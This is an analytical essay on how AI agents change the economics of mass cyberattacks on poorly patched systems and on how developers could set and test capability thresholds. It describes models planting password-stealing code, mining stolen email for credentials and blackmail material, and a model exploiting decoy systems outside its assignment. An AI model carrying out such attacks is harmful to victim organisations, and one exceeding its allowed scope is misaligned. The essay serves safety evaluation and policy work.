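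## What AI adds to older automated attacks, and whether patching can keep up

Botnet operators used ordinary scripts to break into thousands of servers long before anyone used AI agents to do it. People who would count only attacks on hardened targets as a dangerous capability conclude that AI adds little to mass exploitation, and that owners of weak systems can protect themselves by installing patches. How much AI adds depends on which steps of an attack scripts could not already do, and how much patching helps depends on whether owners can install a fix before attackers use the flaw.

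### What each extra victim costs

Around 2010, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that most internet users escaped harm despite ignoring most security advice because attackers have to make a profit. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, and non-scalable if its cost grows in proportion to that number. Phishing is the standard example of a scalable attack. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on one of his talks, notes that ten million emails cost hardly more to send than five million.

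Suppose an exploit costs $2,000 and running a script against each server costs one cent. Attacking 10,000 servers costs $2,100, and attacking 20,000 costs $2,200. If each server instead requires $400 of human labour, the labour costs $4 million for 10,000 servers and $8 million for 20,000.

A scripted attack is limited because it must treat all victims alike. An attack that requires knowledge of each particular victim doesn't scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florencio and Herley, 2011) gives the example that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people, so she has to find victims who are worth more than average.

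Profitable targets are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker can tolerate failing 19 times out of 20. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it, even though doctors have had decades to improve the test. Most people who could be robbed at a profit are therefore safe, because attackers can't identify them.

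Even after a break-in, turning access into money is difficult. Banks reversed fraudulent transfers, so thieves needed helpers, or money mules, to pass the money on in a form that nobody could reverse. Each mule was useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft far more than the supply of stolen passwords did. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

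Herley was writing about individuals, and organisations have more worth stealing. Cryptocurrency has also made it easier to collect a ransom without a money mule. But the distinction between an attacker's one-time costs and his costs per victim applies to organisations too.

| Step in a mass attack | What the cost grows with | Who did it before AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reachable servers | Hardly anything | Scripts |
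| Writing the exploit | Number of flaws | Skilled people, unless someone had published one |
| Running the exploit | Hardly anything | Scripts |
| Repairing it for unusual servers | Number of configurations | People, or nobody |
| Exploring the network behind each server | Number of victims | Mostly people |
| Finding what is valuable in stolen data | Number of victims | Keyword searches, then people |
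| Extortion | Number of victims | A standard ransom note, then people |

Scripts already find servers, run the exploit, and complete attacks that end with installing a cryptocurrency miner, but they do not carry out the steps that cause the most damage to each victim.

Criminals had begun to reduce the labour in those steps without AI. Some groups specialise in breaking in, then hand over access to ransomware groups. Google Cloud reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Ransomware gangs still have to work on each victim afterwards, but some of the speed that people attribute to AI comes from better organisation.

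### Attacks fitted to each victim

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will let attackers target many victims while tailoring the attack to each one. The researchers work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities. In their simple formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A language model can raise the profit per victim by reading what is on each machine and choosing the most lucrative use for it. It can also lower the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw enough to make software with a few hundred users worth attacking.

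Their most relevant experiment concerns what happens after a break-in. An attacker who controls a web server usually copies the database, which stores passwords in scrambled form. He would do better to change the login page so that it sends him each password as the user types it. Any competent programmer could do that on one server, but a script can't do it on thousands, because the login code differs from one program to the next.

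Carlini and colleagues set up five web applications written in four programming languages and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each server, with the same instructions every time. On the first attempt, the model found the login code in all five and added lines that sent the passwords to the researchers. Its only failure was that it couldn't restart one of the programs, because of how the researchers had installed it.

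This kind of step used to require a person for each victim. But nobody was defending the five applications, which were well known and in their recommended set-up. Thousands of applications that different people have modified over the years would be much harder to attack.

A second group of experiments tested whether models could sort through stolen data. The researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its reports were wrong. A language model found more than 600 and was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. When the researchers translated a sample into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords in each language, while the model did about as well as in English. The ability to search in many languages would help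 a campaign that enters organisations in dozens of countries more than one aimed at a single company.

The better result cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or roughly 40 to 70 cents per employee, while the conventional tool processed all the emails for $1.50. Without being told what to look for, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, and no other model the researchers tried could do it reliably.

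To test the other half of their argument, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, which they considered too expensive for an attacker given how few people use each extension. Checking the reports could add more to the cost than running the model. If each check took an hour at $50 an hour, the total would be $990 per serious flaw.

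Carlini and colleagues described most of these attacks as feasible but not yet profitable, and expected falling prices to change that. They noted that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. They also argued that models' mistakes matter little to a criminal, since an attack that fails on a tenth of the victims loses only a tenth of its value. That is true if failures don't harm the attacker, but a mistake that alerts one victim may lead a security company to warn all the others, as GreyNoise did after the PaperCut campaign.

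An agent that explores each network is still not scalable by Herley's definition, because its cost grows with every victim, but that growth matters less if each attack is much cheaper. The attacker in the earlier example needed one success in 20 and a sign 500 times as common among profitable targets as among others. If an agent makes each attack a hundred times cheaper, he needs only one success in 2,000 and a sign five times as common, so he can attack nearly everyone instead of searching for the right victims.

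None of the experiments tested extortion, so whether victims would pay more to keep a secret than to recover their files is a guess. A criminal who found 10,000 people's secrets would still have to negotiate with each person or trust a model to do it.

### The price of a deep break-in

Irregular measured some of these costs directly around the end of 2025 in *When Success Rates Mislead*, which proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's tests, a leading model had to exploit a known flaw and move from one machine to another inside a network. It succeeded in only about 4 percent of attempts, but an attempt cost about $40 on average, so the expected cost per success was $965.

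A gang that demanded $100,000 from each small company could cover that cost if one victim in a hundred paid. The gang might also spend less per success than Irregular did. Successful attempts cost only about $7 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed attempts ran until they hit a limit. If every success cost less than $10, an attacker who ended each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success.

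Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets and don't mind failing. It is a poor guide for a spy targeting one particular ministry, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in. A model with a 4 percent success rate can therefore be profitable against a large number of poorly defended targets but nearly useless against a single hardened one.

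However, Irregular ran the model repeatedly on the same challenge, so a model that succeeds on one attempt in 24 would not necessarily take over one real network in 24. It might succeed easily on some networks and never on others, and real networks may have defences that the test lacked. The price is also about a year old, and newer models do much better in Irregular's simulated networks.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues more broadly that a software company with 50 employees has so far been safe from expert intruders mostly because experts had more worthwhile uses for their time, and that it can no longer rely on that protection. The PaperCut campaign only partly fits this prediction, because the agents entered hundreds of small organisations but took full control of about 3 percent.

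### What investigators saw in real attacks

The strongest evidence against AI having a large effect comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins during 2025. In March 2026 Google Cloud wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. In 32 percent of cases attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, and in 11 percent they got in by deceiving someone over the phone.

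That judgement deserves weight because a company selling protection against AI attacks had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But an unpatched server counts as a basic failure whether a person or an agent exploits it, so finding one at the start of a break-in doesn't show which did. Mandiant's clients are also organisations that can afford to hire investigators, and a school that never notices an intruder won't appear in its figures. Most importantly, the judgement covers 2025, and by November 2026 the same company was describing agents that turned patches into attacks without human help.

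Google counted 141 vulnerabilities exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. These counts suggest a change but don't show its cause. Google suggests that most of the growth came from n-days, and that attackers may be using AI to compare versions and study patches. It says only that this "is possible", in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026).

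If the two counts cover the same flaws, n-days account for about four of the seven extra exploited flaws a month, and zero-days for the other three. N-days also started from a much lower base and more than doubled. The 22 zero-days in August inflate the monthly zero-day average for 2026, which would be about nine without that month.

There are other explanations for the rise. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, up from 5,045 in January, so attackers had more to choose from. Part of that growth reflects a change in record-keeping, because some projects now assign catalogue numbers automatically. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) gives Google's example of about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none of which attackers are known to have used as a zero-day. Attackers exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.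 ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that, with numbers this small, a few busy criminal groups can change the monthly count.

The count had also risen steeply before 2026. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, a year in which Mandiant saw no breaches as the direct result of AI. Another doubling in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what AI contributed. A count of flaws also doesn't measure how many organisations attackers entered through each one. For example, the two PaperCut flaws add two to Google's total regardless of the number of victims.

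### Who is faster

Organisations have been getting slower to fully patch their systems. An annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon examines how quickly organisations fix the flaws in a catalogue kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so these are the most urgent to patch. CyberScoop reports that the roughly 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

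The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so AI attacks in 2026 can't explain this. Organisations simply had about 50 percent more of these flaws to deal with.

Qualys, which supplied data for the study, gives a median of 9 days in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 9-day figure is probably typical for a single machine and the 43-day figure for the last affected machine in an organisation, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and over four years the total rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million, but fell as a share of the total from about 45 percent to 35 percent.

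By Google's measure, the first attack already came before the patch on average in 2025, but individual cases are easier to interpret. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. By the seventh day, five more groups were exploiting it too, Help Net Security reports. The main PaperCut attack also began about four days after the first patch, with a weekend in between.

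A shorter patch window would leave more machines unpatched when a working exploit arrives. The table shows the share still unpatched at that point, assuming that owners fix half of the remaining machines in each successive period of equal length.

| Time for owners to fix half the machines | Exploit arrives on day 4 | Exploit arrives on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 94% | 98% |
| 9 days | 73% | 93% |
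| 1 day | 6% | 50% |

Real patching is less regular than this, since some machines update themselves overnight and others never do, but the pattern doesn't depend on those details. A faster exploit makes almost no difference to slow owners, because nearly all their machines would have been open anyway. Careful owners lose the most, with their exposure rising from 6 percent to 50 percent. Halving the time the slowest owners take to patch would also help them little, since about 88 percent of their machines would still be open on day 4.

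Some governments have concluded that owners must patch within hours rather than weeks. In May 2026 India's national cybersecurity team asked organisations to fix flaws under active attack on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, according to the Hindustan Times. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) recommended treating serious flaws as emergencies and installing patches automatically where possible. Because a faulty update can stop a business as effectively as an attack, it also recommended testing patches in advance, which takes time that a small organisation may not have.

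AI helps defenders find flaws, but in the short run that means more patching. Every flaw that a researcher reports and a manufacturer fixes becomes an n-day on machines without the patch. Half of the flaws that Google attributes to AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. If Hacktron's agent had not found the BeyondTrust flaw, it might have stayed unknown to attackers, or criminals might have found it and used it for months.

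Owners could cope more easily if they knew the one flaw in 431 that attackers would choose. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after someone has exploited it, so an owner who waits for the listing starts patching late. Qualys found that the organisations with the best records don't wait for the listing.

### Systems without a usable patch

Prompt patching can't stop attacks that happen before a patch exists. Mandiant found that the three flaws attackers used most often to break in during 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, SecurityWeek reports. At least two were initially zero-days. Criminals were exploiting Oracle's product by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can get a head start even when free software has a diligent team. Before the official PHP fix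 appeared in October 2026, someone had published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code, the Hindustan Times reports, so anyone could compare the corrected code with the existing version before ordinary users had a release to install.

The first patch may also be incomplete. PaperCut's manufacturer issued a second set of patches later the same day and told customers who had already updated to install it too. Researchers at the security company watchTowr then found several ways around the patches, along with another flaw that let outsiders skip the login, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026).

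Many PaperCut customers had no patch to install. The first patches covered only versions 25 and 26, and the second set added version 24. Huntress, which later investigated the ConnectWise attack, was tracking about 2,500 PaperCut installations. Of these, 47 percent ran version 23 or older, so nearly 1,200 servers in this sample had no patch.

Their owners could still upgrade to a current version or, as the manufacturer had recommended before any patch was ready, let only trusted addresses reach the server's web page. But upgrading a whole product takes more work than installing a fix, and restricting access requires somebody to read the warning and know how to do it.

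Other devices have no such person. Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways sit at the edge of a network, where anyone on the internet can reach them, and most can't run the security software that watches ordinary computers. Flaws in these devices made up 14 percent of those that attackers exploited in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). In one espionage campaign, intruders stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, Google Cloud reports, while many organisations delete their records after 90 days. Some equipment, like most of the French supermarkets' refrigeration controllers, is too old to patch, and its owner can only replace or disconnect it.

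### Neglect and bad timing

Whether an owner is to blame for a weak target depends on how long a usable fix had been available, and to whom. An organisation whose server was compromised through React2Shell in November 2026 had eleven months to install the patch, and it is hard to call that anything but neglect. It is harder to blame hospitals for scanners that only the manufacturer could update.

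The PaperCut victims are a mixed group. Those with a current version had about two working days between the first patch and the main attack. That was probably enough time for a bank with staff on call to install the patch, but it may well have been too little for a school with one technician. Those on version 23 had fallen behind long before, either by choice or for lack of money. The organisations that attackers entered before the manufacturer's first warning were not at fault for running the software, though they were perhaps wrong to leave a print server open to the whole internet.

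For the first day or two after disclosure, nearly everyone who uses the product is unpatched. The PaperCut operator started late, but his agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in just under four hours. If he had started when the patch came out, he would have reached well-run organisations as well as neglected ones, though he might have got less far inside the well-run ones.

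The disputed capability is therefore two different capabilities. A model that can only exploit year-old flaws with published exploits does what Metasploit and a script already do, against owners who could have prevented the attack. If a model can turn a new patch into a reliable exploit the same day, attackers no longer have to wait for a working exploit, and they get it during the only period when even careful owners can't rely on patching.

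## How a threshold for mass exploitation could be written and tested

A threshold for mass exploitation has to specify how old the patch may be, because turning a new patch into a reliable exploit the same day is a much more dangerous ability than repeating last year's attacks. It also has to specify how many organisations one operator must compromise in a day, how deeply, at what cost and with how much human help. Finally, it needs a comparison with the best tools that don't use AI.

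### What the rule has to specify

The definition of a compromise can change a result more than thirtyfold. In GreyNoise's timeline, the PaperCut operator entered just over 220 servers on the first day of his main attack and about as many on the second. His campaign counts as 440 compromises if running one command is enough, but only 12 if the definition requires control of the Windows network.

The cost per compromise should include failed attempts and the operator's time. A dollar limit becomes easier to meet when the price of running a model falls, even if the model hasn't changed.

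Human involvement is usually partial. About 80 minutes after the PaperCut operator started work, his agents needed his permission to continue, and he later interrupted some of their runs. A rule could therefore set a maximum number of minutes of human work per hundred victims instead of requiring full automation. Investigators don't yet have a standard way to record human involvement. In one study, Anthropic classified all 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, the usual catalogue of attack techniques, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI that directs a whole attack by itself.

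The age of the patch determines which attacks the rule can cover. GreyNoise reports that the security company VulnCheck found attackers used about 29 percent of the exploited flaws it listed for 2025 on or before the day each flaw was published. A rule about n-days would miss the first attacks on these flaws but would cover later attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

How much a model adds depends on who uses it. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found that unskilled attackers get poor results from AI and struggle to improve what they have built, while skilled ones build highly effective attack platforms. Jackson and colleagues complain that developers often don't specify which kind of attacker they mean. Comparing one attacker's results with and without AI can also mislead. The Zhuhai operator stole data from three organisations by hand while his agent broke into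 none, but the agent attacked different products, so the difference doesn't show what AI added.

Magic has come closest to specifying such details. One of its conditions describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million for computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specifies the attacker, the time and the money, but not how high the chance must be.

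### Three possible wordings

The three wordings below are illustrations, and no developer uses them.

The threshold *The model can exploit known vulnerabilities in unpatched systems without human help* is too low, because GPT-4 arguably met it in the 2024 study, more than two years before the PaperCut campaign. The word "can" is also ambiguous. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) quotes Unit 42's description of the Zhuhai agent as "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", although the agent broke into nothing. Assessors could disagree about whether the agent met the threshold, depending on whether they relied on that description or on the result.

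*The model significantly increases the number of poorly secured organisations that a low-skilled attacker can seriously compromise.* This wording covers the right danger but is too vague. If a test showed an increase from 20 organisations a day to 30, assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that was significant, and a developer in a hurry to release its model would probably favour the view that it was not.

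*With the model, one operator of moderate skill can take control of the networks of at least 100 organisations within three days, and at least 50 more than he could without AI. He spends at most $10,000, works for at most eight hours, and uses a vulnerability whose patch is at most a week old.* This threshold is precise, but a developer could game it by testing the model on 150 well-kept networks and truthfully reporting fewer than 100 takeovers. The developer could also make the gain from AI look small by picking a vulnerability that is unusually hard to exploit, or by giving the operator without AI an unusually good exploit. To prevent this, an outside body would have to choose the vulnerabilities, the networks and the comparison tools, and the rule would have to set a share of the vulnerable organisations instead of a count.

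The number 100 also has to be justified by an estimate of harm. If each takeover cost $250,000, a campaign that just met the third wording would cost $25 million, and 40 such campaigns a year would cost $1 billion. The PaperCut campaign, with 12 takeovers, would fall far short of the threshold, but just over 300 campaigns like it in a year would also cost $1 billion. The right number therefore depends on how many operators would use the model, which no test of the model can measure.

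### A test on a thousand organisations

Developers already have a list of abilities to test for. The Frontier Model Forum names five that may show that a model has reached a cyber threshold:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target without human help

Developers are supposed to check whether the model does the five things on the list significantly better than other available resources. Gaining privileges concerns how far an attacker gets into a system, but nothing on the list measures how many systems a model can attack, and the only kind of target it mentions is a hardened one. A model could become ten times better at attacking many schools at once and score the same on all five. This gap is surprising because the Frontier Model Forum also suggests that developers study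 NotPetya and the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, both of which did so much damage because they reached so many machines.

A test of breadth would need a simulated population of perhaps 1,000 organisations, each with a server that the attacker can reach and a small network behind it. Testers already build such networks one at a time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a 32-step intrusion in a simulated network without human help, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). The institute stressed that the networks were small and weakly defended, which limits what the result shows about banks but makes the networks a reasonable starting point for simulating organisations with weak security.

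The test should use flaws that attackers could exploit widely. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* explains why a recent WordPress flaw was so serious. WordPress sites are usually open to the internet, the flaw was in the core program rather than an optional add-on, and exploiting it required no login or unusual setting. Testers could select recent flaws by the same criteria.

Patch levels should then match real data for each product. WordPress's developers forced automatic updates, so a realistic population would have few vulnerable sites after a few days, but nearly half of the PaperCut installations that Huntress tracked had no patch available. Some servers should also have unusual settings or a filter in front of them, since both stopped attacks in the PaperCut campaign. Testers would have to estimate some of this, because internet scans often misreport a server's software version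 and show very little about the network behind it.

The population has to be large because deep compromises are rare. If an agent takes over three networks out of 100, its true rate could be from about 1 to 9 percent. If it takes over 30 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 2 to 4 percent. But all 1,000 attempts rely on the same exploit, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do with another flaw. Testers would have to repeat the test with perhaps 20 flaws.

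Two groups of similarly skilled operators would attack the same population of systems, one with the model and one with the best scripts and exploit collections that don't use AI. The table shows invented results for a flaw whose patch is four days old.

| Result | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent, including the operator's time | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Organisations entered | 200 | 300 |
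| Organisations entered per $1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Networks controlled | 3 | 45 |
| Networks controlled per $1,000 | 0.6 | 9 |

In this example the model increases breadth by half and depth fifteenfold. A test that stopped at the break-in would miss the increase in depth, and the model would seem only slightly better than a script. The gain would also be smaller for older patches, because the group without AI can use a reliable exploit once someone has published it. Testers should therefore run the comparison with patches that are a day, a week and a year old.

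Compromises per dollar can mislead without a fixed budget. An agent that spends $10 and breaks into the five easiest servers scores 500 per $1,000, but it hasn't shown that it can compromise hundreds. Testers should give every group the same budget and also report the total number of compromises.

The test would be dangerous to run because it is meant to make an agent attack every vulnerable system it can reach. In an earlier test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited decoy systems outside its assignment 49.5 percent of the time when it had no explicit safety instructions, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted customers in November 2026, did so 0.07 percent of the time. Testers would need to cut the simulated population off from the internet completely rather than rely on the model to stay inside it.

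### From a score to an argument about risk

A score alone doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could use scores to argue that it is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and aviation and nuclear energy companies already use them. The template is for the simplest kind, in which the developer argues that its model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

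The developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target, which may be hardened or soft. The developer then replaces each scenario with something it can test. Applied to mass exploitation, the argument could run as follows:

1. **Scenario.** Someone with technical training but no hacking experience uses the model to take over many organisations through a newly patched flaw.
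2. **Claim.** The model does not make him as effective as an attacker of the next level of skill.
3. **Test.** People of both levels attack the simulated population without AI, which gives the score that separates them.
4. **Evidence.** The inexperienced operator stays below that score with the model, and independent reviewers check the records.
5. **Assumptions.** The simulated organisations resemble real ones, and the testers got the best performance they could out of the model.

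Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down what could defeat the argument. For example, testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, and volunteers in an experiment may lack a real criminal's persistence.

They advise developers to begin with scenarios in which an attacker needs the least sophisticated abilities to cause harm. A model that can't manage these is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. A developer that followed this advice, and accepted that mass exploitation could do unacceptable harm, would test attacks on poorly defended targets before well-defended ones.

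The template measures a model's contribution by whether the attacker moves up a level of skill, so it could miss an attacker who goes from four organisations a day to 400 without becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs more work to cover larger and more frequent attacks. The population test could fill this gap if its levels depended on how many networks an attacker takes over as well as how difficult they are to take over.

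Once a model exceeds the score, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using the ability, rather than that the model lacks it. This requires different tests. The best models of 2026 have probably reached this point for weak targets, given their results in simulated networks.

### Three anchors applied to three models

Published evidence covers only part of what each anchor requires.

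| Model | Hardened targets | Many weak targets | Expected harm of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the 2024 study | Not triggered. It exploited known flaws and usually needed a description | Triggered under the first wording. Evidence missing for the third, since the test had no population of organisations | No sign of it and no published estimate |
| DeepSeek model in the PaperCut campaign | Not triggered by the campaign, which used n-days. Tests on hardened targets missing | Triggered if break-ins count (395 named organisations). Not triggered under the third wording (12 networks). Gain over tools without AI unknown | Not triggered by the campaign's known losses. Harm from all users of the model unknown |
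| GPT-6 Astra | Triggered for software, according to OpenAI. Not triggered for fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests | Evidence missing, though its results in simulated networks suggest that it would be triggered | No published estimate |

The gap between how well models attack weak targets and hardened ones seems to be widening. Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the 11 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench in February, but that Astra later solved eight at least once and GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11. Yet GPT-6 Cyber could not defeat a fully hardened target either. A developer that tested only fully hardened targets would have seen no change while its models became far better at complete attacks.

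A threshold for weak targets would hardly affect Astra, because OpenAI has already placed the model at its strictest level. It would matter more for models that can take over neglected networks but can't find new flaws in a browser. Many cheaper models and some open ones probably fit that description.

### Safeguards and what they cost defenders

A developer whose model crossed the threshold could check how customers use the model for signs of a mass attack. It could also require customers to prove they own the target systems before letting an agent attack more than a few addresses, and close the accounts of customers who break this rule.

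This would catch careless attackers, but it might have missed the PaperCut operator, whose AI repaired an ordinary attack program between runs. The notes Blackpoint Cyber recovered look much like those of any software project, so the company running the model might have seen a customer fixing bugs rather than 440 break-ins. Attackers are also dividing their work among several models and suppliers, so no single company sees enough to recognise an attack, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out. They propose an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would combine their evidence.

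A developer could instead restrict help with exploiting newly patched flaws, for example by refusing to write exploits for those fixed in the last two weeks unless it has verified the customer. This would apply when mass exploitation is most dangerous, but that is also when a security department most needs an exploit to check which of its servers are really open to attack and whether a temporary fix works.

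Verification helps some defenders much more than others. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a company must prove its identity, use managed devices and multi-factor authentication, and pass a review of its security practices. Individual researchers need an invitation, an identity check and a physical security key. A school's only technician is unlikely to qualify, although education was the hardest-hit sector in the PaperCut campaign.

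OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. They also used its help to write exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 360 of them already known, and have reported 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. The school benefits from this work only when it installs the patches.

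OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to give defenders advanced AI before powerful offensive abilities become widely available. If so, ordinary defenders can't make up later for the months in which a safeguard keeps them from using a model. The limited time is also a reason to keep those abilities away from attackers for as long as possible. Whoever sets a threshold has to balance these two aims, and lighter restrictions on mass exploitation would make that easier.

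### A lower tier with lighter duties

OpenAI already attaches different duties to different levels of capability. Its framework, revised in 2025, describes a High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. Mass exploitation by AI fits the description of High because it is an old kind of attack done faster and more thoroughly.

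A tier for weak targets could have even lighter requirements. The developer might have to run the population test on each new model, share the result with national cybersecurity agencies, watch for mass attacks and limit the model's help with newly patched flaws. It would not have to pause training or withhold the model.

False alarms matter less when crossing the threshold triggers only light duties. Suppose each alarm leads to duties that cost the developer $5 million and prevent $50 million in harm if the alarm is real. The duties are worth the money if more than one alarm in ten is real. A pause that cost $200 million and prevented the same $50 million in harm would not be worth it even if every alarm were real.

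This addresses the worry about wasted effort, but not the complaint that every new model would cross the threshold. If every model did, the light duties would become ordinary requirements for any capable model. That may be sensible, but the developer would then need a second threshold, set at a higher number of takeovers, above which stricter duties apply. Without one, it could cite the lower tier as proof that it had dealt with mass exploitation, however capable its models became.

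### Attackers who use open models

No threshold at OpenAI or Google would have stopped the PaperCut operator, because he used a DeepSeek model. GreyNoise doesn't say which version he used or whether he ran it on his own machines. If he paid for DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed his account. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and no AI company or cloud provider can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own hardware.

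The Zhuhai operator used Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek had neither published a safety framework nor promised to, and that the developers of GLM and MiniMax had promised one but not published it. So four of the five model families he used came from companies that had published no threshold for either hardened or weak targets.

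A developer's threshold can still affect which models are released with open weights. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, so making a safety case for one takes more foresight. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore run the population test with refusals and monitoring turned off, and allow for the better agents that others will later build around the model.

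The benefit of safeguards on closed models depends on how far those models are ahead of open ones. If an operator could take over the networks of 12 organisations with an open model and 120 with a closed one, safeguards that kept him from using the closed model would spare 108 organisations in each campaign. Once an open model could take over 120, the same safeguards would spare none. Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat slowing the spread of dangerous abilities as one of four layers of defence, alongside protecting systems, detecting AI attackers and disrupting them. The time gained by slowing the spread is useful only if people use it to work on the other three.

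A government institute can run the test on an open model without the developer's permission, and it could use the result to warn owners of unpatched systems even if nobody could restrict the model. If an agency had learned in May 2026 that a free model could use a four-day-old patch to carry out hundreds of break-ins, it could have spent the summer persuading schools to take their internal servers off the open internet.
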